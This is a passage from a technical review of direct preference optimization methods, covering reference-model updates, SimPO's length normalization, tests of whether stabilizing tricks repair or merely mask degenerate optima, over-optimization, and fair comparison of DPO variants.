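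The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama-3-8B, with $\alpha=0.8$ and $\tau=32$.

| Starting model | Loss | Frozen reference | Soft updates | Hard updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base with SFT | DPO | 18.2 | 27.3 | 27.7 |
| Base with SFT | IPO | 14.4 | 29.5 | 28.1 |
| Base with SFT | KTO | 14.2 | 14.7 | 16.5 |
| Instruct | DPO | 40.3 | 43.5 | 42.8 |
| Instruct | IPO | 35.6 | 43.6 | 42.6 |
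| Instruct | KTO | 33.1 | 37.9 | 41.3 |

The scores for frozen references come from an earlier paper rather than from new runs. Yuan, Yu and colleagues later tested DPO and TR-DPO side by side. TR-DPO raised the score from 24.3 to 31.8 on the base Llama model and from 40.9 to 46.7 on the instruct model, but by only 2.3 and 1.4 points on two Mistral models. TR-DPO therefore seems to help, though the benefit varies a lot between models.

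Results on narrower tasks were also mixed. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Pythia models of three sizes on dialogue and on summaries of Reddit posts, then had GPT-4 compare TR-DPO with DPO on 500 samples each. Hard updates won more comparisons than they lost in five of the six settings, and soft updates in three.

### How updates hide drift

After a hard update, the loss returns to 0.693 and the gap to zero, so both curves show only the change since the last reset. Suppose the policy's log-odds on a pair rise by 20 nats between resets, with beta at 0.1. After ten intervals they have risen by 200 nats, but the logged gap has never exceeded 20 and the loss has never fallen below 0.127. Under the same simple gradient descent calculation, the 200-nat rise takes about 8,400 units of training with these resets, compared with nearly 50 billion with a frozen reference.

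The KL penalty resets too. If each interval solved the RLHF objective exactly for the same reward, every reset would multiply the policy's probabilities by another factor of $\exp(r/\beta)$. After $K$ intervals, the result would be

$$\pi_K(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\exp\Big(\frac{K\,r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model. This is the solution for a single run with beta divided by $K$. Ten full intervals at beta 0.1 therefore have the same optimum as one run at beta 0.01, so a paper that reports only beta 0.1 greatly overstates the constraint on total drift.

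Soft updates hide even more. With $\alpha=0.6$, a value that Gorbatovski and colleagues used, the reference catches up with the policy almost immediately. If each step widens a pair's gap by 0.1 nats, the gap settles at about 0.17 nats and the weight stays close to 0.50 throughout the run, so the loss barely changes, whatever the policy learns. The weight also no longer shrinks on pairs that the policy already orders correctly, as it usually does in DPO, so only the learning rate and the length of the run limit how far the policy moves.

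Gorbatovski and colleagues measured drift separately, as the KL divergence from the original SFT model on dialogue prompts. At the same divergence, GPT-4 rated models trained with reference updates higher than DPO models on qualities such as coherence and helpfulness. The updated models also reached their best scores at larger divergences than DPO models did. Updating the reference therefore helped by letting the policy move further from its starting point before quality fell, not by keeping it close.

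A team that updates the reference should save the starting model's log-probabilities for a fixed set of pairs and use them as the baseline when logging the KL divergence, the gap, and the log-probability of preferred responses. If the team measures only against the current reference, a preferred response could lose 5 nats in each of ten intervals between updates, or 50 in total, while the logs never show a fall of more than 5.

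### Removing the reference

The simplest reference-free loss drops $\delta_{\text{ref}}$ from DPO, so every pair's target starts from equal odds. Liu, Liu and Cohan prove that this corresponds to an RLHF objective that rewards the policy's entropy, or randomness, instead of penalizing its distance from a reference model. On Mistral 7B, this loss scored 12.8, compared with 16.3 for DPO, and its responses averaged 745 tokens instead of 359. *$\xi$-DPO* (2026) warns that simply removing the reference causes an imbalance between preferred and dispreferred responses.

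This loss worked best at a beta of 100. At that value, a pair's weight falls below 1% once the policy favours the preferred response by 0.05 nats. Training therefore corrects the order of a pair and then almost stops widening the gap, which may be why the model did not break down.

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, drop the reference but add two other changes. They divide each log-probability by the response's length in tokens, and they subtract a fixed target margin $\gamma$:

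$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\Big)$$

SimPO's beta is not comparable with DPO's. With beta at 2 and two 200-token responses, each nat of log-probability changes the score by 0.01, as it would in DPO with beta at 0.01. With $\gamma$ at 1, the pair's gradient weight is 0.73 when both responses have the same average log-probability. It drops to 0.50 when the preferred response's average is higher by 0.5 nats per token, or 100 nats over the full response. Like the target margins discussed earlier, $\gamma$ does not give the loss a finite optimum on a pair with one label.

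Liao and colleagues found that tuning either hyperparameter improved SimPO's results on MT-Bench, and that the margin had the larger effect. SimPO's ranking against other methods depends heavily on how well each one is tuned.

SimPO needs less computation because it runs only one model. Liao and colleagues put the saving in training time at about 20%. SimPO also saves memory, but according to a footnote in *SimPO*, DPO can compute the reference model's log-probabilities once before training, so it doesn't need to keep that model in memory either.

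### What length normalization changes

*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) explains SimPO's appeal by saying that its scores rank responses in the same order as the model's likelihood at generation time. This is only guaranteed for responses of equal length. For example, if a preferred response has 300 tokens, each with probability 0.6, and a dispreferred one has 100 tokens, each with probability 0.5, SimPO scores the preferred response higher because its average log-probability is −0.51 nats per token against −0.69. But its total log-probability is −153 nats against −69, so the model is far more likely to generate the dispreferred response.

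SimPO uses a response's average log-probability per token. Exponentiating these averages does not give probabilities that sum to one, as DPO's derivation requires, so that derivation doesn't cover SimPO. *Conditional Equivalence* makes the same criticism and calls SimPO's reward a heuristic. By the test in the first section, length normalization is a stabilizing trick if a paper claims to optimize the RLHF objective. SimPO may still work well, but its results are not evidence for that objective.

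Length normalization also changes which policies have the same loss. If the responses are equally long, lowering both log-probabilities by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged, so P1 and P2 still have the same loss. The same change reduces the loss if the preferred response is longer and raises it if the preferred response is shorter. For example, when the preferred 300-token response and the rejected 100-token response each lose 30 nats, their per-token averages fall by 0.1 and 0.3 nats, so the margin grows by 0.2 nats. This resembles DPO-Shift with a factor above one, the setting that made Llama 3-8B produce unreadable text. A dataset whose preferred responses are mostly longer could therefore encourage likelihood displacement.

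SimPO's loss has no reference model, so it doesn't measure drift from the starting model. A team can still save that model's log-probabilities for logging.

Some methods fall between DPO's pair-specific margin and SimPO's fixed one. AlphaDPO sets the margin by interpolating between the policy and the reference, according to *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026). Liao and colleagues use no reference model and shrink the margin when the preferred response is much more specific to the prompt than the dispreferred one. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) keeps DPO's reference but takes its margin from a second, less strongly preferred pair. To stabilize training, it clips that margin to a fixed range and computes it with a slowly updated copy of the policy. A gain from this method could come from the adaptive margin, the clipping or the policy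 copy, so each needs its own ablation.

### Changing beta by pair or over time

Beta also controls this constraint by changing how far each pair's target lies from the starting point set by the reference. Yuan, Yu and colleagues describe β-DPO as adjusting beta during training according to data quality. ε-DPO adapts beta to individual pairs.

When annotators disagree, changing beta moves the best gap, as the formula for $\delta^*$ shows. For pairs with one label, the best gap is infinite at any beta. Liao and colleagues argue that beta only changes the steepness of the sigmoid and doesn't move the solutions, but this holds only for pairs with one label.

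DPO's derivation allows beta to vary between prompts, but not between pairs that share a prompt. Varying it between prompts works because both responses in a pair still share the same beta, so the normalizing term cancels. To see why varying it within a prompt fails, suppose response A has a reward 1 higher than B, and B has a reward 1 higher than C. If beta is 0.1 for A against B, 0.2 for B against C, and 0.1 for A against C, the optimal gaps in the log-ratio of policy to reference are 10, 5 and 20 nats. But the gap between A and C must equal the sum of the other two, which is 15, so no policy can satisfy all three.

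When beta changes on a schedule, the result depends on the earlier values and how long each one lasted, as well as on the final value, because real runs stop before convergence. Only the final value would matter if training converged to a finite optimum. Lowering beta from 0.1 to 0.01 during a run raises the optimal gap for a 73% preference from 10 to 100 nats, much as resetting the reference ten times would.

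Implicit rewards are also harder to compare when beta varies, because doubling beta doubles them all even if the policy hasn't changed. Plotting the gap in nats, along with the beta used for each pair or step, separates changes in the policy from changes in beta.

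## Testing whether a trick repaired the objective or hid its fault

A trick can raise a benchmark score by changing which policies minimize the loss, or just by keeping one training run away from a bad minimum that the loss still has. The score alone doesn't distinguish these cases, so a team needs further experiments.

### The masking charge

The charge that a trick masks a fault has four premises:

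1. The loss has a degenerate optimum.
2. Training without the trick moves the policy towards that optimum.
3. The trick leaves the optimum in place.
4. The reported metric cannot detect the problem.

If all four are true, a better score is no evidence that the objective is sound, and the fault may return in a longer run or on another task.

Algebra can determine whether a degenerate optimum exists and whether the trick removes it. A quick check is to compare the loss at P1 and P2. If the values are equal, the loss doesn't penalize making the preferred response 100 times less likely. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, prove more generally that such losses can have infinitely many minima that favour unseen responses. Their example uses two conflicting labels on one pair, but a loss can leave likelihoods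 underdetermined even when no labels conflict.

Rafailov and colleagues tested whether training moves towards such a solution, using a small recurrent network that chose one of three actions at each step of a tree. The data contained one preferred path and one dispreferred path. After SFT on the preferred path, DPO, IPO and SLiC all lowered the probability of both paths, and some paths outside the data gained a substantial share. The finite targets in IPO and in SLiC's hinge loss did not prevent this.

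A team can check the metric by computing it for a policy known to be bad. The loss, the log-ratio gap and reward accuracy fail this check because they are identical for P1 and P2. A win rate on sampled responses would detect P2, but could miss damage to tasks outside the test.

All four premises therefore hold for label smoothing, IPO, the hinge loss, a clip on the gap and a loss floor when plain DPO displaces likelihood on the same data and the only evidence for the trick is a metric based on the gap. They also hold for early stopping and a lower learning rate, because neither changes the loss. They do not all hold for an SFT term summed over tokens, because it penalizes P2 heavily.

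### Remove the trick, then vary its strength

The first test is to train the same model on the same data without the trick. If held-out preferred responses become less likely and the output gets worse, and both recover when the trick is restored, that suggests the trick repaired the objective. If the trick improves the benchmark but the likelihood of those responses falls just as far with it as without it, the trick more likely hid the fault.

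*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, 2026) lacks this control. Yuan trained Qwen3.5-4B on preference pairs about financial filings, using a length-normalized DPO loss plus an SFT term. Accuracy at assigning a query to one of five categories fell from 93.8% to 63.6%, while accuracy at extracting fields from a document barely changed. Because every run included the SFT term, the results can't show whether it limited the damage, contributed to it or made no difference. Yuan acknowledges this and leaves the control to future work.

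The comparison also needs several random seeds. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compared DPO variants on GSM8K with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and five seeds each. DPO-Positive averaged 53.6% (standard deviation 1.8 points) and plain DPO averaged 49.8% (2.3 points). The p-value for the difference was 0.019, above the threshold of 0.0026 set by correcting for 19 comparisons. A team could use the usual threshold of 0.05 if it had planned in advance to test only DPO-Positive, but not if it tried 19 variants and picked the winner.

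Next, the team can raise the trick's coefficient from zero. If the trick repairs the objective, held-out likelihood and output quality should rise together over a fairly wide range of coefficients. If quality improves only once the added term dominates the gradient, the preference loss contributes little to the gain. If quality improves while likelihood keeps falling, the team should look for another explanation of the gain.

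*Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Shi, Land and colleagues, 2024) reports such a sweep on Cohere's Command R models, combining three values of beta with four weights on the SFT term. The term had little effect on the win rate when it hardly changed the likelihood of preferred responses. When it raised that likelihood, the win rate could fall. The term therefore controls likelihood, but raising likelihood doesn't always improve the win rate.

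A team can also sweep beta with and without the trick. *GAW-PO* weights tokens so that training doesn't suppress the correct parts of a dispreferred response. With these weights, performance kept improving as beta fell through the range where plain DPO deteriorated. Working over a wider range of beta is better evidence that a trick repaired the objective than higher peak performance, which may come from more tuning.

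### Train past the usual stopping point

If the trick repaired the fault, quality should level off in a longer run. If it only delayed the fault, quality will eventually fall as it does without the trick.

This difference may not show after a single epoch. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, DPO and SquaredPO were almost level after one epoch, with length-controlled win rates of 29.6% and 29.2% on AlpacaEval 2 and scores of 7.925 and 7.924 on MT-Bench. DPO's win rate on summaries collapsed only in later epochs, while SquaredPO's held steady.

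*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* found a similar pattern on UltraFeedback. DPO's win rate rose for the first few epochs and then dropped on every base model tested. The win rate of the paper's pessimistic ensemble levelled off instead, once the ensemble had two or three members. On two of the models, adding more members made the ensemble worse, because each member learned from a smaller share of the data.

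A trick that only slows training will also delay the decline in quality. Plotting quality against the KL divergence from the starting model, instead of the step count, can show whether this happened. If runs with and without the trick follow the same curve, the trick changed only how fast the policy moved along it.

Rafailov and colleagues used this plot to examine a penalty on response length. The penalty raised length-corrected win rates, but they still rose and then fell as the divergence grew, perhaps even more sharply than without the penalty. The penalty improved the property it targeted but did not fix over-optimization, in which quality declines while training continues to improve the training objective.

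### Find out where the probability went

It is a good sign when held-out preferred responses stay likely, but the model may still be damaged. In Yuan's runs, preferred responses stayed close to their reference probability, and at least 96% of the margin came from suppressing dispreferred ones. By the end, each token of a dispreferred response was about 1.2 million times less likely on average.

Meanwhile, the log-probability of correct answers on the test tasks fell by 0.15 nats per token for field extraction, 1.04 for tool calls and 1.47 for query categories. The SFT term may have kept responses like those in the preference data likely, but it did not do the same for correct answers in other formats. A held-out set should therefore include tasks that differ from the preference data. The size of the fall was also a poor predictor of lost accuracy, which was only 3.5 points for tool calls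 but 30 for query categories.

Numerical precision also affects the preference margin. Yuan trained on a model compressed to four bits per weight, and the margin was 2.4 times larger on that model than when the same trained weights ran on the uncompressed one. A team should measure likelihoods at the precision it will use in deployment.

How much a falling likelihood matters seems to depend on the task. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) tried 16 DPO configurations for agents that use tools and found that a positive implicit reward for the preferred response was a better guide to good checkpoints than the margin or accuracy. *Surgical Post-Training* (2026) argues that reasoning requires correct answers to become more likely, not just more likely than wrong ones. Shi and colleagues, who mostly tested open-ended generation, found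 the best win rates at intermediate likelihoods. This fits the distinction between benign and catastrophic displacement.

Sampling from the model and classifying the outputs shows whether an apparent collapse is harmful. Yuan sorted the outputs into exact matches, equivalent answers, wrong answers and broken formats. Partway through training, extraction accuracy was 61.6% when only exact matches counted. Accepting equivalents, such as "1" for "Item 1", raised it to 98.8%, so almost all of the apparent collapse was harmless.

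The query categories told a worse story:

| Point in training | Correct | Invented category | Valid but wrong category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 20 | 85.2% | 0.1% | 14.8% |
| Margin of about 3 | 58.7% | 19.6% | 21.7% |
| End | 63.6% | 10.6% | 25.8% |

Accuracy recovered slightly after the middle checkpoint because the model invented fewer categories such as "TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2". But it also chose the wrong valid category more often, which accuracy alone would not have shown.

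Shi and colleagues suggest two signals that take less compute and that a team can log throughout training, both based on the ten most likely next tokens. The first is the entropy over those tokens, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability among them, and the second is their total probability. Under DPO and IPO, entropy rose early in training and then fell, and the turning point often coincided with the peak in the win rate. Under the hinge loss, entropy kept rising but the total probability fell, so the output became more random. Neither signal has a universal threshold, so each team has to calibrate both against sampled outputs.

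### Change the data or the learning rate instead

If better data or a lower learning rate brings the same gain, the trick may only have compensated for a bad dataset or an optimizer setting. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, filtering out pairs with similar responses did at least as well as adding an SFT term. In Xiong and colleagues' math runs, a lower learning rate made plain DPO work. The trick is more likely to have repaired the objective if it still helps after a team cleans the data and tunes the learning rate separately with and without it.

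Some faults are purely in the data. In the tool-calling study, the agent first trained on pairs that lacked the instructions it would receive in deployment, and its average reward fell from 0.349 to 0.296. Including those instructions in the new pairs removed the mismatch, which a likelihood floor could not have done.

Unreliable labels can also make a trick that restricts training look like a repair of the objective. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025) found that DPO with unreliable labels needed very strong regularization to avoid over-optimization, which left the policy little room to improve on the SFT model. Any limit on training may then help by reducing what the policy learns from wrong labels. Repeating the comparison on a carefully checked subset would show whether the benefit depends on label errors.

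### What each trick leaves open

The table applies the algebra from the earlier sections. "Accepts" means the loss has its minimum there or can keep falling as the policy moves in that direction.

| Trick | What it bounds | Separates P1 from P2? | What the loss still accepts | Where trouble would appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative DPO, IPO, reward distillation on labelled pairs | The gap, at a finite target | No | The target gap with an unlikely preferred response | Preferred log-probability |
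| Hinge loss, clipped gap | The push on the gap beyond a threshold | No | Any larger gap, with an unlikely preferred response | Preferred log-probability |
| Robust DPO, ROPO, target margins | Nothing on a pair with one label | No | An infinite gap | Gaps on individual pairs |
| Floor on the average loss | The average loss | No | Enormous gaps on some pairs | Spread of the gaps |
| Dual clip | The push on each response | Only once a clip takes effect | A nearly certain preferred response | Preferred log-probability early in training |
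| Chi-squared penalty with its clip | The reward difference the loss counts | Yes | A less likely preferred response, if the dispreferred one is rare enough | Preferred log-probability |
| SFT term | The average fall in preferred log-probability; weakly if averaged over tokens | Yes | A nearly certain preferred response, far from the reference | KL from the start; variety of samples |
| DPO-Positive, DPO-Shift below one | Nothing, but a fall costs more | Yes | An unlikely preferred response, offset by a rarer dispreferred one | Both log-probabilities |
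| Bounded-DPO | The gain from suppressing the dispreferred response | Yes | A nearly certain preferred response | Dispreferred log-probability, which may barely fall |
| PRO | The probability of each labelled response | Yes | Many ways to divide probability among unseen responses | Sampled outputs |
| Cal-DPO, NCA | The target for the preferred log-ratio | Yes | A preset rise, whether or not it suits the response | Both log-probabilities |
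| KTO, first version of APO | The push on each response | Slightly | No low-likelihood minimum, but the gradient fades there | Preferred log-probability |
| SquaredPO | Nothing, but beta grows as a response falls | Yes, but favours P2 at beta 0.01 | Two unlikely responses | Preferred log-probability |
| Masked end tokens | Which tokens the loss counts | No | Responses that never end | Length of samples |
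| Updated reference | Movement since the last update | No | Unlimited total drift | KL from the starting model |
| Stronger or clipped reference | The starting point of each pair's target | No | An infinite gap | Preferred log-probability; samples |
| SimPO | Nothing on a pair with one label | Not at equal lengths | An infinite gap per token | Total log-probability; KL from the start |
| Early stopping, lower learning rate | Movement during the run | No | Everything the original loss accepts | Quality against KL |

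A "yes" means only that the loss distinguishes these two policies.

### The objection that nobody trains to the optimum

The main objection to the claim that these tricks hide a faulty objective is that real runs stop long before the loss drives the gap to infinity. Early stopping is itself a form of regularization, and if the model is good when training stops, a degenerate optimum further along may not matter.

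The simple gradient descent calculation for one pair shows how early stopping acts as regularization. At beta 0.1, stopping after about 1,020 units of training leaves a gap of 22 nats, the same as the target of conservative DPO with 10% label smoothing. Stopping after 2,040 units leaves a gap of 29 nats, the target with about 5% smoothing. Doubling the length of the run therefore has roughly the same effect on the gap as halving the smoothing rate. Early stopping also limits how far the preferred response's probability can fall, which label smoothing does not.

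The two 2024 studies of over-optimization give the objection some support. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarize Reddit posts using DPO, IPO and SLiC, with seven values of beta for each method. As held-out preferred responses became less likely, win rates first rose and only later fell, so some displacement accompanied better output.

Shi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with models of 7 and 35 billion parameters. Win rates were not highest when preferred responses were most likely and dispreferred ones least likely. Lower likelihoods came with more varied outputs, and higher likelihoods with better recall of facts on two question-answering tests. The win rates were based on a reward model's judgments, so its biases may have affected where they peaked.

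Both studies also show how easily a run can train for too long. In Rafailov and colleagues' loosely constrained runs, most models peaked within the first quarter of an epoch. Some of Shi and colleagues' DPO and IPO runs deteriorated after 1,000 steps, about halfway through the UltraFeedback data. Stopping after one epoch, which many teams consider cautious, would have been too late in these cases.

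Rafailov and colleagues fitted the rise and fall with a formula from earlier work on RLHF:

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d), \qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ are fitted. If $R$ measures improvement over the starting model, it peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ and returns to zero when $d$ is $e$ times as large, which is about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. A quadratic in $d$ fits about equally well but puts the return to zero at four times the KL divergence at the peak. The data are therefore better evidence that $R$ rises and then falls than they are for a particular formula.

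A team can't rely on the loss to find where performance peaks. Within each model size, Rafailov and colleagues found no clear relationship between reward accuracy and win rate, and the loss was a similarly poor predictor of win rate. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) notes that this mismatch can arise when probability moves to bad responses outside the data. In the pessimistic-ensemble paper, stopping DPO at the lowest evaluation loss selected a suboptimal checkpoint.

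The preference margin may be no better. Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, trained LLaMA-2-7B at 13 values of beta and found a correlation of −0.91 between the final margin and the model's score on logic questions. But there were only three such questions, and margins at different betas are hard to compare. In the parallel Mistral-7B runs, the margin rose from 1.4 at beta 0.0005 to 8.3 at beta 0.1. If those margins include the factor beta, as implicit rewards do, the underlying log-ratio gap fell from 2,800 to 83 nats.

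Pollanen also tested whether lowering beta partway through training could undo damage. Mistral models trained for 200 steps at beta 0.02 and then 200 at 0.01 averaged −0.12 on the logic questions, compared with 0.29 for models trained for only 200 steps at 0.01. Pollanen attributes the difference to the earlier training at a higher beta. But the first group trained for twice as long, so over-training could also explain the difference. A run of 400 steps at 0.01 would distinguish the two explanations.

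Finite targets may make it less important to stop training at the right point. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, IPO over-optimized less than DPO, and the largest IPO model showed little or no decline. IPO also stayed closer to the reference at the same beta, which may explain part of its advantage. These results are some evidence that IPO repairs the runaway gap, though it leaves P1 and P2 tied.

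A run that stops early can produce a good model even if its objective has a degenerate optimum. But if the run's success depends on when it stops, the stopping rule is one of its stabilizing tricks, and the metric used to choose the checkpoint is no longer independent evidence of quality. A team can test how much quality depends on stopping time by evaluating checkpoints at half, one and two times the usual training length on a separate set of prompts. If quality is about the same at all three, the degenerate optimum is probably irrelevant to that run.

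## Comparing methods and reporting the tricks they used

A test of one trick keeps the rest of the training recipe fixed, but comparisons between methods often don't. A new loss may come with an SFT term, a lower learning rate, a stronger reference model or a longer hyperparameter search, and the paper may still credit the whole gain to the loss. For example, HyPO's lead over DPO came partly from a stronger reference model and an extra margin.

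### The precedent from reinforcement learning

Researchers ran into the same attribution problem with PPO. Its code contained several details outside the core algorithm, such as rescaled rewards and a learning rate that fell during training. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas et al., 2020) tested PPO and an older algorithm, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), with and without these details on simulated robots, and found that the details accounted for most of PPO's advantage over TRPO. PPO also did about as well without its clip, which was supposed to be its distinguishing feature.

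The same design works for preference losses. A team that proposes a new loss with an SFT term needs to run both DPO and the new loss with and without the term. If DPO with the term matches the new loss with the term, the new loss has added nothing measurable.

### How tuning can create a gain

Suppose two losses are equally good at every setting, and each measured win rate has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) gives about that standard error for AlpacaEval 2 with an 8-billion-parameter model. A single score is right on average, but the best of 7 scores is too high by 1.1 points on average, and the best of 36 by 1.7. A team that tries 36 settings for its own loss and one for DPO should therefore expect its loss to score 1.7 points higher, even though the two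 are equally good.

Scoring the chosen models on fresh prompts removes this error but not the real benefit of a longer search, which can be much larger.

### Eight losses under one protocol

Gorbatovski and colleagues, some of whom had developed TR-DPO, compared eight losses using the same data and starting models. Two of the losses, ORPO and ASFT, normally skip the separate SFT stage. They have no reference model, and they add an SFT term to a preference term. Let $q_w$ and $q_l$ be the exponentials of the two responses' average log-probabilities per token. The preference terms are

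$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\log\frac{q_w}{1-q_w}-\log\frac{q_l}{1-q_l}\Big),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{ASFT}}=-\log q_w-\log(1-q_l)$$

The team moved the SFT term into its own stage, then trained on the preference term alone. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama 3.1 8B, with both stages trained on UltraFeedback.

| Start | Loss | ORPO | ASFT |
|---|---|---|---|
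| Base model | Preference term and SFT term | 14.8 | 14.5 |
| After SFT | Preference term and SFT term | 13.4 | 11.4 |
| After SFT | Preference term only | 24.1 | 16.4 |

DPO scored 23.4 after the same SFT stage. That is 8.6 points above ORPO in its published form, and a reader who saw only that comparison might have attributed the lead to DPO's reference model. The lead disappears once ORPO gets the same two stages. Lack of tuning doesn't explain the published form's low score, because the team tried 24 combinations of learning rate, term weight and training length for it and only three learning rates for the higher-scoring two-stage version.

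Gorbatovski and colleagues suspected that the SFT term was redundant because the preference terms of ASFT and ORPO both already contain $-\log q_w$. It is redundant in ASFT, whose preference term is 0.115 for P1 and 4.711 for P2 if each response is a single token. In ORPO, the rest of the preference term nearly cancels $-\log q_w$ when both responses are unlikely, and the values are 0.001 for P1 and 0.011 for P2. Removing the SFT term therefore removed most of ORPO's penalty for an unlikely preferred response, yet the benchmark score rose.

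That fits Xiong and colleagues' finding that the SFT term can hurt a model that starts out strong. But the search never weighted the SFT term less than the preference term, so the result provides little evidence about small coefficients such as Llama 3's 0.2.

ORPO and ASFT normally have no beta. The team added one that multiplies the log-odds, and tuned it for an 8B model trained first on UltraChat, a set of conversations, and then on UltraFeedback. Tuning this one extra parameter added 3.46 points to ORPO and 8.27 to ASFT. ORPO rose from about 24.8 to 28.3, which moved it from below DPO, at 26.8, to above it.

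### Pairwise and pointwise losses

The next table shows the full comparison. Scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, and the number of settings is the number of combinations of beta and learning rate in the 8B search.

| Loss | Type | Settings tried, 8B | Best beta, 8B | Best score, 3B | Best score, 8B | Mean of best three, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | 18 | 0.003 | 11.4 | 26.8 | 26.2 |
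| IPO | Pairwise | 18 | 0.001 | 11.2 | 28.2 | 27.1 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 7 | 1 | 10.6 | 27.7 | 27.0 |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 24 | 0.5 | 10.7 | 28.3 | 25.7 |
| APO, first version | Pointwise | 28 | 0.003 | 10.4 | 23.2 | 22.5 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 36 | 0.0003 | 10.3 | 23.2 | 22.5 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 24 | 0.0003 | 10.6 | 23.2 | 22.8 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 24 | 0.1 | 10.6 | 20.8 | 20.3 |

A pairwise loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores, while a pointwise loss has a separate term for each response. Cal-DPO is grouped with the pointwise losses, although it also has a pairwise term. On the 8B model, every pairwise loss beat every pointwise one, by 5.1 points on average. There are 70 ways to label four of the eight losses as pairwise, and no other labelling gives a larger difference, so the p-value is 1/70 (0.014). On the 3B model, the average lead was only 0.5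 points and most differences were within error, though the pairwise group still did better on two of the four measures. On Mistral 7B, every pairwise loss again beat every pointwise one.

SimPO beat NCA by 4.4 points even though NCA had 36 settings and SimPO had 7, so the unequal searches don't explain this result. The range of learning rates is a better reason to doubt it. On the 8B model, three of the four pointwise losses did best at the lowest rate in the search, so an even lower one might have helped them. But on Mistral, all four pairwise losses also did best at that lowest rate and still came out ahead.

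The ranking within the pairwise group is much less certain. ORPO has the highest single score at 8B but the lowest average over its three best settings, so it could rank first or last of the four depending on which figure is reported.

DPO's best beta at 8B was 0.003, about a thirtieth of the common value of 0.1. A paper that runs DPO only at 0.1 may be beating a badly tuned baseline.

Tuning beta can also disable a trick. IPO's finite target is 5 nats at a beta of 0.1 but 500 nats at the best-performing beta, 0.001. Cal-DPO's targets at its best beta are 1,667 nats above and below the reference model, and no response of ordinary length can gain that much log-probability. These runs probably never reached the limit that the names "IPO" and "Cal-DPO" imply.

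### Why the pairwise losses may have won

A pointwise loss changes when both scores for a prompt rise or fall together, so training also has to adjust their overall level. Gorbatovski and colleagues think this uses capacity the model could otherwise use to order difficult pairs. In their toy experiment, networks with one to eight hidden units learned to rank numbers. When all the scores for some prompts were higher, pairwise losses did better than pointwise losses at intermediate network sizes, but there was little difference at the smallest and largest sizes.

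A pairwise loss doesn't change when the scores of both responses shift by the same amount. If the scores are log-ratios, the loss therefore doesn't determine how likely each response should be, a problem called likelihood underdetermination. This permits policies like P2, but it might also help the model learn the ranking. A pairwise loss that wins on AlpacaEval 2 may still need a check on likelihood. The team plotted quality against KL divergence but didn't plot the likelihood of preferred responses, so the comparison doesn't show whether the winning losses lowered that likelihood.

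But this explanation fits Cal-DPO poorly. Suppose the log-probabilities of both responses have fallen by 100 nats at the tuned beta. Cal-DPO's two squared terms then push the preferred response up with a slope of 3,533 and the other down with a slope of 3,133. Because these nearly balance, Cal-DPO barely constrains the overall level of the log-probabilities at this setting, yet it scored similarly to the other pointwise losses.

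The cleanest evidence for the pairwise advantage comes from runs that kept the score formula fixed and changed only how the loss used it. The team trained Qwen2.5 models on math problems and averaged their accuracy over six tests. At 14B, using the score from AlphaPO, a loss without a reference model, the pairwise version reached 31.6% and the pointwise version 29.2%. With a score based on forward KL divergence, the pairwise version reached 28.4% and the pointwise version 27.5%. At 7B, the differences were 0.3 points or less.

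The ranking of methods also depends on the test. Every pairwise loss in the main group beat every pointwise one on the 14B average, but Cal-DPO had the highest GSM8K score, at 87.6%.

### Twenty variants with fixed settings

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, the five-seed comparison that included DPO-Positive, trained on GSM8K and kept the settings fixed instead of tuning each method. Of its 19 variants, only SimPO differed significantly from DPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct after correction for multiple comparisons, and it did worse, scoring 38.2% against DPO's 49.8%. The paper concludes that practitioners "can safely use vanilla DPO".

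The data support a weaker conclusion. The best variant, ORPO, scored 53.9%, and an uncorrected 95% interval for its lead over DPO runs from about 1.3 to 6.9 points. The paper states that five seeds give an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference. But given how much DPO's scores varied across seeds, a standard power calculation shows that the difference would have to be almost 8 points to have that chance of detection under the corrected threshold, so a variant that was truly 4 points better would usually go undetected.

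ORPO's lead also illustrates the attribution problem. The study ran ORPO with its SFT term, and SFT alone scored 54.4% in a separate comparison with three seeds, so the preference term may have contributed nothing. But SFT trained on the dataset's own answers, while the preference pairs came from the model. Only SFT on the same preferred responses would show whether the preference term helped.

The runs were also short, since the configuration appears to give about 150 updates. At the start of training, when the gap is zero, DPO, conservative DPO, robust DPO, IPO and the hinge loss all push every pair in the same direction with the same relative weight. Their gradients differ only by a constant factor, which the AdamW optimizer largely removes because it rescales each update by the recent size of the gradient. The losses start to affect training differently only as the gaps widen. A short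 run can show that the choice of loss matters little early on, but it can't test a trick that protects against a fault late in training.

### SimPO from last to first

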